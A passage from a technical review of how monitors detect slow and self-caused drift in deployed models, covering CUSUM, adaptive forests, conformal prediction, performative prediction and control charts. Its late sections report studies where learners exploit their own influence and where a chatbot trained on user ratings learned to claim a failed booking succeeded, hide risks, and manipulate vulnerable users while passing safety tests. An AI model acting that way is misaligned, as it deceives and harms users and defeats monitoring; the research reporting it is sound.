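Under Reset, the software lost about seven points on both measures in the steady-decline simulation, more than the five-point loss allowed for any single update. Baseline prevented this decline but did badly when quality alternated, because the original version was weak and an update could be much worse than the best version so far and still pass. BAC did well in both simulations because it requires an update to be acceptable compared with the original, the latest version and every version in between. A more lenient variant, which enlarged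 the error budget whenever a clearly better version appeared, gave almost the same results.

The drawback was slower approval of good updates. When every proposal was four points better than the current version, specificity over the run averaged 75.3% with BAC, 77.0% with Reset and 79.0% with Blind.

The patient population did not change in any of these simulations, so the updates alone caused the decline. Feng and colleagues also tested BAC on a population that changed in cycles, where updates that were worse on average looked better at certain times. BAC approved some of them, and average specificity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for the original version. A lasting drift that made the data harder for every version would worsen the old versions as well as the new one. An update with a 48% error rate would easily pass when compared with earlier versions that now err 50% of the time.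 Preventing bio-creep therefore also requires an absolute limit on errors.

### A race between learning and evidence

Even a monitor with a fixed baseline can miss a change if the model learns quickly. Minato and colleagues studied this with an adaptive random forest, a group of ten decision trees that vote on each prediction and learn from every new example. Each tree has its own ADWIN detector, which replaces the tree when that tree's errors increase. A separate CUSUM monitor with a fixed baseline tracked the forest's combined errors so it could alert a human operator.

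After a sudden jump of size j in the error rate, CUSUM gains j − d per prediction until the forest has recovered. If recovery takes m predictions, the expected gain is (j − d)m, and afterwards the statistic declines again. The paper proves that the monitor misses this burst of errors with a probability of at least 1 − ε if its threshold is at least

s + (j − d)m + √( (m/2) ln(m/ε) )

where s is the value of the statistic at the time of the jump. The last term allows for chance. For example, take a jump of 33 points, a tolerance of 0.01 and a recovery within 50 predictions. If the statistic starts at zero, any threshold above about 29 misses the jump at least 95% of the time.

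Minato and colleagues replayed the same streams with different parts of the forest switched off to find out which part removed the evidence of drift. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in excess errors, the first tree replacement for 0.71%, and later replacements for 0.56%. The first replacement's small contribution still mattered because the statistic was close to the threshold. With a jump of 33 points and a threshold of 50, the monitor detected 49 of 100 changes when the forest could not replace trees, 18 when it could replace one, and none when it could replace them freely.

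Larger jumps were not always easier to detect, because the forest also recovered from them faster. The highest value of the statistic averaged about 5 for a jump of 3 points and about 33 for jumps of 19 to 25 points, but only 19 for a jump of 50 points. The detection rates at different thresholds follow this pattern:

- **Threshold 50:** the monitor detected fewer than 1% of changes of any size.
- **Threshold 25:** it detected no jumps below 11 points, 92% of those near 33 points and 4% of those of 50 points.
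- **Threshold 8:** it reliably detected jumps above 15 points, but raised far too many false alarms once the classifier also made errors before the change.

For jumps below 12 points, no threshold met both the detection target and the false-alarm budget.

On the simulated financial data, Page–Hinkley found 932 of 1,080 changes with an ordinary tree but none with the adaptive forest. ADWIN found 1,063 with the same forest, because it compares recent averages and does not need a long run of excess errors. This advantage depended on frequent checks. In the synthetic tests, an external ADWIN that checked only every 32 predictions, the default in a popular software library, missed over half of the jumps above 35 points.

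Turning off adaptation made most of the changes detectable again. Page–Hinkley found 913 of the 1,080 with a forest that had no internal detectors and never replaced a tree. But after a synthetic jump of 50 points, that forest was about 74.5% accurate, compared with 98.5% for the adaptive one.

### What carries over to slow drift?

Minato and colleagues say their tests cover abrupt changes and leave gradual ones to future work, although the financial streams did include transitions of up to 1,000 steps. A steady drift produces no burst of errors. Instead, if learning removes a fraction w of the model's excess error at each prediction while the drift adds r, the excess settles at r/w, the same formula as for the lag of an exponential baseline. A monitor with a fixed baseline accumulates evidence only if this remaining excess is larger than its tolerance.

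For the adaptive forest, w would be roughly 1/130, because a peak of 33 after a jump of 25 points corresponds to about 130 predictions' worth of errors at the full height of the jump. At the running example's drift rate, the remaining excess would be 0.13 points, well within a tolerance of half a point. This estimate may be too optimistic, because older trees have seen more examples and change more slowly, and gradual drift may not trigger the replacements that a jump does.

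The learning-theory estimates in the earlier section on delay suggest slower learning, with a steady excess of about 1% for clean labels and 4.6% for noisy ones. CUSUM with a tolerance of 0.005 and a threshold of 50 would detect these after roughly 10,000 and 1,200 predictions, respectively. If the drift is 1,000 times slower, even the noisy-label excess falls to 0.46%, which is within the tolerance. So an adaptive model does not always hide a slow drift, but it can hide slower drifts more completely.

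Adaptation can also make a monitor raise so many alarms that an operator is unlikely to find the useful one. On a stream of insect recordings with one gradual transition, Page–Hinkley raised 7 alarms with an ordinary tree and 86 with an adaptive forest. The forest sometimes replaced a good tree because of a chance run of errors, and the new tree then made further errors because it had seen few examples.

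### Coverage can stay on target while the predictions get worse

Some systems recalibrate their outputs and leave the model alone. Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers and chooses the size of the set so that it misses the correct one only, say, 10% of the time. Adaptive conformal inference keeps that promise when the data change. As *When World Models Lie* (2026) describes it, each miss makes later sets larger, and each success allows them to shrink. The rule is

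a<sub>t+1</sub> = a<sub>t</sub> + λ(0.1 − miss<sub>t</sub>)

where a<sub>t</sub> is the miss rate the system currently aims for, λ is a step size, and miss<sub>t</sub> is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.01, a miss lowers a by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. If a falls to zero or below, the set includes every possible answer and cannot miss.

This gives a guarantee for any data, because a cannot fall much below zero. If a starts at 0.1, the number of misses can never exceed 10% of the predictions by more than 11, even over millions of predictions. That is good for coverage, the share of sets that contain the correct answer. But a monitor that raises an alarm only after 50 excess misses will practically never do so, however bad the underlying model becomes.

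In the running example, the classifier chooses between two labels. At a 10% error rate, sets with one label are enough for 90% coverage, which means a 10% miss rate. At a 50% error rate, the system has to include both labels in four out of five sets to keep the same coverage and miss rate, and those sets contain no information about which label is correct.

Dubey and Huo ran an adaptive method of this kind and a fixed threshold on the same language-model scores for questions with ten possible answers. The adaptive method's miss rate was 10.1% without a shift and 10.7% when the questions shifted to philosophy. The fixed threshold's miss rate was 12.6% without the shift and 48.6% with it. An operator who looked only at the adaptive method's miss rate would have seen almost no change.

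The size of the sets would not have revealed the problem either. The adaptive sets contained 8.84 of the ten answers on average before the shift and 8.89 after it. They were nearly useless from the start and had little room to grow. The fixed threshold's sets shrank from 8.63 answers to 5.65, as the model ruled out more answers and was more often wrong. An operator of the adaptive system could have noticed the shift only by tracking how far its threshold had moved.

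Set size can be a better signal when the sets start out small. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that adaptive conformal inference restored coverage under a severe shift, but the sets became much less informative. With a fixed threshold, coverage itself is the signal. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease models, coverage fell from 97% to 22% when the patients came from a different database.

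These were large changes, and a slow drift takes longer to show up even with a fixed threshold. Dubey and Huo ran another small test, with 15 runs per condition. Their monitor raised an alarm in every run with a sudden shift but in only 67% of the runs with a gradual one.

### Monitoring a model that adapts without labels

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model using only new inputs, for example by making its predictions on them more confident. Without the correct answers, nobody can count the model's errors. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the risk monitor of Podkopaev and Ramdas to this case. The monitor averages the error since deployment across all the adapted versions and compares it with a reference still based on the original model.

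The method estimates errors without labels by counting predictions with high uncertainty. It sets the cutoff using 1,000 labelled examples from the original data, and resets it for each adapted version because adaptation can change how confident a model is in general. It then subtracts the share of original examples on which the original model was uncertain but right. If 30% of recent predictions are uncertain and that share is 6%, the error rate is at least about 24%.

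This bound assumes that, after deployment, the share of predictions that are uncertain but right grows by no more than the share that are confident but wrong. Schirmer and colleagues found that this held in most of their tests, but checking it requires the labels that the method is meant to do without.

One test gradually added noise to photographs. Adaptation delayed the rise of the error rate above the tolerance but did not prevent it, and the monitor raised an alarm only slightly later than a version of the monitor that had the labels. On satellite images from successive years, errors rose steadily but stayed within the tolerance, and the monitor correctly raised no alarm. In a third test, too high a learning rate made the model assign every image to the same class, and the monitor detected that too.

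The method worked less well with models that adapt only their last layer. Their uncertainty differed little between right and wrong predictions, so the alarm failed even under severe shifts. The distance from an input to the nearest class prototype worked better than uncertainty.

A more basic problem is that the monitor can miss slow drift when the correct labels change but the inputs do not, because the model's uncertainty stays the same. The bound remains valid, since more predictions are now confident but wrong, but it does not rise, so there is no alarm. Averaging over the whole period since deployment adds further delay. Schirmer and colleagues note that the delays may be too long where a late alarm does much more harm than a false one.

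### Does a drift do harm if the model has absorbed it?

One could object that a monitor should stay silent if the model has adapted successfully, because the user wants correct predictions and the adaptive forest made far more of them than the static one. This is a good argument when feedback is correct and prompt, the measured error is what people care about, and nobody needs to know the cause. Seasonal demand in a shop may be such a case. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor built on this principle, which adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm for harmful changes, including those too extreme to adapt to.

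The argument fails if the feedback is wrong. Suppose the people who label transactions gradually start to accept certain kinds of fraud, until 40% of the labels are wrong, and the classifier learns to match them. It may still disagree with the labels only 10% of the time, so its measured error rate stays at 10% while its true error rate is between 30% and 50%. The model that put every image in one class is a related case, since it had been learning from its own predictions. Labels can also be unreliable because the model has influenced the data it later trains on.

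A measure can also stop representing the goal. Coverage of 90% is nearly worthless if most prediction sets contain every possible answer instead of just one. Feng and colleagues mention a blood test for cancer whose reference standard is a doctor's diagnosis within 30 months. Doctors may define that diagnosis differently, and it is not available for every patient. If diagnostic habits changed over the years, a model retrained on new diagnoses could keep its measured accuracy while becoming worse at finding the cancers that matter.

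The operator may need to know about the change even when the predictions remain correct. If a model compensates for a slowly fogging camera, nobody has a reason to clean the lens, and the fog may eventually become too thick to correct. Schirmer and colleagues call test-time adaptation a temporary solution because the model may eventually have to go offline for retraining. The operator can keep adapting and still get a warning by recording how far the baseline, the threshold or the model's corrections have moved since deployment and comparing that total with a fixed limit.

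## Why is drift caused by the system's own actions hard to flag?

Retraining can keep a model's errors low while the world changes for outside reasons, but it can also drive the change. When people act on a model's predictions, their actions alter the data from which the next version learns. This is called performative drift, and drift from any other cause is called intrinsic. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it predicts is likely to default. The higher payments make a default more likely, so the prediction helps bring about the outcome. Traffic and price forecasts can also change what they predict.

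### A forecast that moves the market

Learning theory usually takes the distribution of the data as given. Perdomo and colleagues let it depend on the deployed model: D(M) is the distribution that results when people act on the predictions of model M. Repeated retraining then replaces each model with the one that has the lowest expected loss on the data its predecessor produced. A model M* is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model:

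M* = the model with the lowest expected loss on D(M*)

A stable model looks optimal on the data it produces, so retraining gives the operator no reason to change it, even if those data are very different from the data before launch.

Suppose a website forecasts how far above their official valuation homes will sell, in per cent. Before launch the average premium is 0.1%, and that is the first forecast. Buyers and sellers then take their cue from the website, so that

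mean premium = 0.1 + 0.99 × forecast

Individual sales vary around this mean with a standard deviation of one percentage point. After every 200 sales, the website retrains by setting the forecast to the average premium of those sales. The table shows the expected path.

| Retrainings | Forecast | Mean premium | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.090 |
| 50 | 4.01 | 4.07 | 0.060 |
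| 100 | 6.38 | 6.41 | 0.036 |
| 200 | 8.67 | 8.69 | 0.013 |
| 400 | 9.82 | 9.82 | 0.002 |

The forecast approaches its stable point of 10%. Homes then sell for 10% above their valuation because the website forecasts 10%, so the forecast is correct.

The average of 200 sales has a standard error of 0.071, so the expected gap is never more than about 1.4 standard errors. A monitor that tests each batch separately, and raises an alarm only when the gap reaches four standard errors, would miss the drift entirely about six times in seven.

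The size of the gap is also a poor guide to how far the market will move. Each retraining adds the current gap to the forecast and leaves a new gap 1% smaller, so the total movement is 0.099/0.01, or 9.9 points. If the feedback were 0.5 instead of 0.99, the first gap would be 0.05, about half as large, but the forecast would settle at 0.2 after moving only 0.1 points, 1/99 as far.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if the feedback is weak enough relative to the shape of the loss function. In this example, the feedback has to be below 1 for this to happen. At 1.01, the forecast would rise without limit, and the gap would reach four standard errors only after about 100 retrainings, by which time the forecast would already be 18%.

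Monitors with a fixed reference do much better. The gaps add up to the total change since launch, so a CUSUM of the forecast errors could detect the drift within about 13 retrainings, when the forecast is 1.3%. A direct comparison with the premium at launch would typically show a difference of more than four standard errors by the third batch. Both monitors would show that the market had moved, but not whether the website was the cause.

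### Errors fall as the data approach the prediction

Many of the monitors in the earlier sections raise an alarm when errors increase, but in the housing example the typical forecast error falls slightly, from 1.005 to 1.000 points.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) shows the same problem in a simulation of classifiers. When a prediction encouraged the source of a case, similar cases became more common. With a simple rule that predicted class 1 for positive values and class 0 for the rest, cases that fitted the rule therefore became more common on both sides of zero. DDM did not detect the drift in any scenario because errors did not increase. ADWIN, applied to the inputs, detected all but the weakest feedback but could not distinguish it from intrinsic drift.

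Error monitors are weakest when the feedback is self-fulfilling. Some other kinds of feedback produce obvious errors. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predictions of 1 and 0, and every prediction is as wrong as possible. Spammers who change their messages to get past a filter also increase its errors.

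Retraining can also keep accuracy constant when the feedback would otherwise reduce it. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2025) simulated loan applicants who adjust their features in response to a credit model. Over ten rounds, the original model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 63.2%, while a model retrained in each round stayed at 71.4%. The average distance between the applicants' features and those at launch grew tenfold. The retrained model's accuracy stayed flat because the simulation moves everyone's features by the same amount, so retraining only has to shift the decision boundary. A monitor that compared the inputs with those at launch would have easily detected the change.

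### When accurate predictions harm patients

A model can even become better at ranking patients because its use has harmed some of them, which is the main result of *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023). In the paper's set-up, patients differ in one binary feature, and before deployment doctors gave a treatment either to everyone or to no one. After deployment, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold.

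One example is radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, a hospital uses a model to reserve it for patients with the best chance of surviving six months. The model learns from past records that patients with slow-growing tumours live longer, so the hospital stops treating those with fast-growing ones. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones it helped most.

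Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours and half have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60% of the slow-growing group and 40% of the fast-growing group survive for six months. Under the new policy, the fast-growing group goes untreated and only 20% of them survive, which lowers overall survival from 50% to 40%. A common measure of a model's discrimination is the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counting as half. The AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the gap in survival between the two groups has widened.

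If the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC stays the same or rises. The model is still harmful if the new policy withdraws a treatment from a group that benefited from it, or gives one to a group that it hurts. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on old data, so a model can pass a validation study and still cause harm. In the paper's simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models also appeared with ordinary treatment effects, and their AUC sometimes rose by more than 0.1.

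A fall in the AUC can be good news. If doctors start treating high-risk patients and the treatment works, those patients do better than the model predicted, and their outcomes become harder to tell from everyone else's. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out which change in the AUC indicates harm in each case:

| New policy | Doctors used to treat no one | Doctors used to treat everyone |
|---|---|---|
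| Treat patients with a high predicted risk | A rise | A fall |
| Treat patients with a good predicted outcome | A fall | A rise |

The table assumes that nothing else has changed and that the old policy was the same for every patient, which is rarely true in a hospital. But it shows why an alarm for a falling AUC can miss a harmful model and lead a hospital to withdraw a useful one.

A model is calibrated if, among patients with a predicted probability of 40%, the outcome occurs in 40%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can be calibrated both before and after deployment only if, for each group, either the treatment stayed the same or the treatment had no effect. This is because a calibrated prediction equals the group's true rate, so if the same prediction is correct before and after deployment, the rate has not changed.

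Useful and harmful models must therefore both lose their calibration. In the example, the model still predicts 40% survival for fast-growing tumours after the true rate has fallen to 20%. A calibration monitor would detect this, but a routine response is to retrain the model. The new model correctly predicts 60% and 20%. With a treatment threshold of 50%, the hospital continues to treat the same patients, so the new model is performatively stable. If doctors adopted the policy gradually and the hospital retrained often, the predictions could stay close to calibrated throughout, while survival fell and the AUC rose.

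Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that American and European medical regulators focus mostly on predictive performance in their guidance on monitoring deployed models. The researchers' results suggest that hospitals should also monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes.

### Nobody observes the world without the system

Even when a monitor detects a shift in the data, the operator can't tell whether the model caused it without knowing what would have happened if the model hadn't been used, and normal operation doesn't record that.

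In the housing example, suppose buyers and sellers ignore the website and look up the average premium of the last 200 sales themselves. The website's forecast is that same average, so the premiums and forecasts would be identical to those produced if people followed the website, including the chance fluctuations. Shutting down the website would stop the rise only if people were following its forecasts. No statistical test on the records of premiums and forecasts can tell the two cases apart, however long the website runs.

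*Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* points out that drifts with different causes can look the same in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, even though they call for different responses. A causal model can tell them apart if its assumptions are right. *Performative Learning Theory* (2026) notes that this approach typically needs strong assumptions about which effects the data can identify. In the housing example, one would have to assume that people do not look up recent sales.

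In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) point out that the standard theory, Perdomo and colleagues' framework, compares one deployed model with another but has no case with no deployed model. It therefore cannot define the effect of deployment itself. A randomly chosen group that the model does not influence would supply the missing comparison, but *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such groups are difficult to set up for some medical models.

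### Updates set the pace of the drift

Performative drift often occurs when the operator updates the model, so each version is in use for only one small step of the change. Intrinsic drift, by contrast, proceeds at a rate that doesn't depend on the retraining schedule.

In the housing example, retraining after every 200 sales produces an initial drift rate r of about 0.0005 points per sale. If the website retrained after every 2,000 sales instead, the drift would be ten times slower, but a monitor that compares each batch with its forecast would detect it more easily. The first gap would still be 0.099, while the standard error of a batch would fall from 0.071 to 0.022. The gap would then be 4.4 standard errors, which would exceed a threshold of four more often than not. Frequent updates therefore speed up the drift and give the monitor less data to check each version.

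Retraining can also change the drift's direction. In Makowski and colleagues' credit simulation, applicants respond to the current model's weights, so each new version gives them a different target. After ten rounds, the distance from the launch data was 1.26 with retraining in every round and 1.07 when the model causing the drift stayed the same. The distance also varied more between runs with retraining. Makowski and colleagues suggest retraining less often when labels are scarce, because a drift that keeps its direction is easier to learn and reverse. Their method trains a network to make drifted data resemble the launch data again. With this correction, the original model was 67.5% accurate in the tenth round, about four points better than without it.

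### Intrinsic drift can mask or amplify the feedback

Real systems usually have both drift caused by their own actions and drift from outside causes. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) model the data at each time as a mixture in which a share of 1 − α responds to the deployed model and a share of α follows outside causes. The stable point that retraining moves toward therefore shifts over time. Their upper bound on the total loss from lagging behind this point grows with the distance it moves.

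In the housing market example, if a tenth of sales ignore the forecast and have an average premium of 0.1%, the stable point falls from 10% to 0.92%. Even a small unaffected group can therefore limit the feedback. If the average premium in that group then slowly rises to 1.1% for outside reasons, the direct effect on the whole market is only 0.1 points, but the stable point rises to 1.83%. The increase raises the forecast, which raises premiums in the other sales and so raises the next forecast.

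An analyst who found the outside cause would correctly explain why the rise began but account for only about a ninth of its size. Such a drift has no single cause that an alarm could report. The feedback also amplifies random variation. In the original example, one batch's average varies by 0.07 points, but because each error carries over into the next forecast, the forecast eventually wanders by about 0.5 points around its expected path. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, proves for a simple linear model of chatbot conversations that stronger feedback makes comparisons between models noisier. If the feedback is strong enough, collecting more turns from each user even increases the noise.

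### Imposing predictions to test for feedback

If passive records cannot identify the cause, the operator can change the predictions deliberately and see whether the data respond. Gower-Winter and colleagues' method, CheckerBoard Performative Drift Detection, does this for classifiers:

1. Divide the range of one input into groups, for example values below and above zero.
2. Predict class 1 for every case in one group and class 0 for every case in the other, whatever the model would have predicted.
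3. Swap the two predictions after a fixed number of cases, called the trial length, and keep alternating.
4. For each class, compare the first 100 and last 100 cases of every trial, and calculate how the density of cases that received correct predictions changed, and how the density of those that received wrong ones changed.
5. Test whether the two sets of changes differ. If they do, the predictions are probably influencing which cases arrive.

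The alternation helps to cancel intrinsic drift, since a steady outside change affects trials with either pattern.

Most tests used 100,000 cases, trials of 1,000 cases and 50 runs for each setting. Feedback strength is how much one encouraging or discouraging prediction changes the weight of that kind of case. Initial weights lie between 0 and 1. The table gives detection rates from two of the experiments.

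| Feedback strength | Self-defeating feedback | Feedback in one class only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false detections) | 10% | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4% | 10% |
| 0.001 | 50% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 94% | 96% |

At a strength of 0.0001, the method did no better than chance. Longer trials raised the detection rate at every strength because the feedback had more time to build up. Across all experiments, false detections occurred in 0% to 20% of runs. Gower-Winter and colleagues consider this low, but they set the significance level at 1%, so a rate of 10% is ten times the nominal rate. The method also tests only once, at the end, and repeated testing on a live stream would need a stricter threshold.

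Outside changes caused few false detections in the simulations. Sudden changes reduced the detection rate when they came more often than the predictions switched. Slow changes had little effect, but the paper describes how a cluster of cases that drifts from one group into the other during a trial could cause a false detection or hide real feedback. Detecting weak feedback requires longer trials, which give such a cluster more time to cross.

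The detector also has to control much of the stream. When a normal classifier with its own feedback handled a quarter of the cases, the detection rate fell from 100% to 58%, and when it handled half, the rate was 4%. A finer pattern raised these rates to 100% and 12%. A classifier that guessed at random, and so caused no feedback, could handle up to three quarters of the cases before the detection rate fell much. The normal classifier was pushing the data towards a stable state, in which there is no performative drift left to detect. A test therefore works best at launch, before the operator has any evidence of a problem.

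Because the test's predictions alternate regardless of the truth, about half of them are wrong. In 100,000 predictions, that means 50,000 errors, compared with 10,000 for a classifier with a 10% error rate. The test would thus cause 40,000 excess errors, five times as many as the entire drift causes in the running example. An operator might accept this for film recommendations. In lending, it would mean refusing creditworthy people and approving loans that others cannot repay, and in medicine it could mean withholding treatment. Gower-Winter and colleagues say that another method is necessary where deliberate misclassification is unethical or infeasible. Limiting the test to borderline cases would reduce the harm, but it would reveal feedback only in those cases.

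There is little evidence yet from real systems. Gower-Winter and colleagues added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on the drinking water and loan datasets, except when the feedback was weakest, but it failed completely on the credit card dataset, where only 0.17% of transactions belonged to the rarer class. A year later, Makowski and colleagues knew of no public dataset with known performative drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* still presents CheckerBoard as the method for distinguishing performative from external causes.

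### When a learner gains by changing its data

The feedback described so far is a side effect of prediction, but training can also reward it, because a model's score improves if the world becomes easier to predict.

A coin example from Perdomo and colleagues shows how a learner can lower its error by shifting the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the chance of heads is 70% when the prediction is 50%, and rises by 0.2 points for every point added to the prediction. A prediction of 75% is stable, because heads then come up 75% of the time. But a prediction of 83% has a lower expected squared error (0.183 instead of 0.188), although heads come up only 77% of the time, because it makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. A learner that takes its own influence into account would therefore overstate the chance of heads. Tsov, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative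 Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, found that optimising for performative effects can have larger side effects on outcomes than ignoring the shift.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when learners come to exploit "auto-induced distributional shift", a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. An incentive to cause such a shift exists whenever the shift would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learning method would find it given unlimited capacity and experience, and hidden otherwise. A particular learner may still fail to exploit a revealed incentive.

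In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for the current round is zero for both. But a prediction above 0.5 for one number removes the randomness of the other in the next round, so a learner can reduce its later error by making a larger one now. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test by predicting values near zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often failed. Those that had made their own later predictions easier scored better at selection time, so their behaviour spread, although the scoring rule had not changed.

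The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always gains half a point now and loses a full point in the next round. An agent trained to consider only the present reward should defect, but population-based training again produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any population. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly encountered cooperation after cooperation, which gives 0 points, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. It therefore learned to cooperate without looking ahead. An operator can't reliably remove the incentive by training a learner only on immediate rewards.

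Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender whose suggestions changed users' interests and their loyalty to the service. Population-based training reached higher accuracy sooner and changed both the interests and the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders with accuracy above 60%, so stronger learners caused more of it. An accuracy monitor would have shown steady improvement.

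The researchers tried to remove the incentive by rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from changes it had made. This largely worked in the two simple tests, although cooperation still reached 20% in some settings, but it did not work in the recommender simulation. The environments were small and artificial, and the researchers built in the influence on users, so the results show that the choice of training method matters but not how often the problem occurs in practice.

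### Recommenders and language models

Later work tries to estimate a recommender's influence on users before it is deployed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) fits a model of how users' preferences change, simulates a new recommender on it, and compares the predicted preferences with shifts that count as safe. In simulations, recommenders trained with a penalty for unsafe shifts stayed much closer to the safe ones. The method doesn't require deploying a harmful recommender, but it depends on a correct model of how users choose, and nobody can observe preferences directly. Clicks are a poor substitute for preferences. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) notes that consumption data may reflect impulse instead of benefit, and describes earlier findings that feedback loops make users' choices more alike without making them more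 useful.

With chatbots, the influence can be much more selective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users rated the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users were considering a harmful action and gave better ratings later in the conversation if they had gone through with it. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to act and then rate it well.

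In a therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of users vulnerable to such tactics. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and encouraged their harmful plans, while it behaved normally with everyone else. A monitor that measures the share of bad conversations would record a rise of at most two percentage points, even if every vulnerable user received harmful advice. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the originals on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the manipulation.

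Users can also adapt in ways that make a better model look worse. In an example from Li, two chatbots each write usable replies to 90% of routine requests, but the newer one writes more excellent replies. It also succeeds on 70% of difficult requests, compared with 30% for the older one. Users who receive an excellent reply come back with a difficult request, while those who receive a reply that is only usable come back with another routine one. In the second round, the newer model succeeds on 72% of requests and the older model on 83%, because the newer model now gets mostly difficult requests.

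The same effect can hide a decline. A model that discouraged users from making difficult requests could gradually raise its success rate without getting better at anything, and an alarm for falling success would not go off. Li shows that comparing two models on a fixed set of prompts removes this effect, but also leaves out how each model changes what people ask. Li therefore recommends reporting the mix of prompts each model receives along with its success rate on each type of task.

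## Which monitors catch slow drift, and at what price?

Many of the monitors that missed slow drift in the earlier examples had a reference that moved with the data. A fixed reference avoids this, but it usually comes from a noisy sample, and the sample's inaccuracy can look like drift. Over a long stream, a monitor with a fixed reference will also react to harmless changes. The remedies below address these problems, but they require things such as correct labels, more computing or a decision by the operator about how much extra error is acceptable.

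### Charts built for a trend

A likelihood-ratio chart for a linear trend considers every point at which a drift could have begun. For each possible start s, it fits the slope that best explains the data since then and measures how much better that line fits than the old baseline:

evidence(s) = ( Σ j · y<sub>s+j</sub> )² / ( 2σ² Σ j² )

Here y is an observation minus the baseline, and j runs from 1 to the number of observations since s. Later deviations get more weight because a slope would make them larger. The chart raises an alarm when the highest value over all starts s passes a threshold.

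On a steady slope, the chart accumulates about as much evidence on average as the best possible monitor, which is given the slope in advance. The chart needs a somewhat higher threshold because it searches over slopes as well as start times. When false alarms are very rare, it performs better overall against linear drift than CUSUM or EWMA charts.

Fitting a straight line instead of a step contributes little to this. A chart that tests for a sudden step at every possible start time can still capture 8/9 of the evidence by placing the step a third of the way into the drift, so its detection delay is only 4% longer than the trend chart's. The trend chart's main advantage is that it also estimates the slope. After 4,000 predictions under the running example's drift, the estimate is typically within about 20% of the true rate, so the operator can judge how soon the errors will become serious.

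A trend test can work without a baseline. In the running example, a line fitted to the latest 5,600 predictions has a slope about four standard errors above zero. But the test is only about 15% more sensitive than comparing the two halves of the same window, and detecting a drift 1,000 times slower would require a window 100 times as long.

CUSUM and EWMA charts are simpler, and their settings matter more than the choice between them. Knoth's *Package 'spc'* reproduces published run lengths for both under steady drift. Each chart in the table raises one false alarm per 1,730 observations on average. Drift rates and tolerances are in standard deviations of a single observation, and the EWMA weight is the newest observation's share of the average.

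| Drift per observation | CUSUM, tolerance 0.25 | CUSUM, tolerance 0.75 | EWMA, weight 0.035 | EWMA, weight 0.23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 470 | 317 | 440 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 317 | 215 | 297 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 69 | 56 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.2 | 15.5 | 13.8 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

A low tolerance or a long memory helps detect slow drift but delays detection of fast drift by about one observation. The Shewhart chart, which has no memory, does much worse on slow drift. It needs 96 samples to detect a drift of 0.01, compared with 54 for an EWMA chart with the same false-alarm rate, according to figures that Knoth takes from *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*.

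The running example's drift is only 0.000033 standard deviations per prediction, slower than any in the table. Averaging the predictions in groups of 45 raises it to 0.01 standard deviations per group, which is within the table's range. The true error rate changes 45 times as much from one group to the next as from one prediction to the next, and the averages are less noisy. CUSUM with a tolerance of 0.25 detects the drift after 57 groups, or about 2,600 predictions, when the error rate is 12.6%. That is sooner than the 3,700 predictions calculated earlier for CUSUM, but this chart raises about five times as many false alarms, and the earlier calculation left out random variation.

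Very slow drift remains a problem for these charts too. Knoth's tables include three EWMA charts that give a false alarm every 500 observations on average. A drift of 0.0001 shortens the mean wait for an alarm only to between 424 and 482 observations, so an alarm is very weak evidence of drift.

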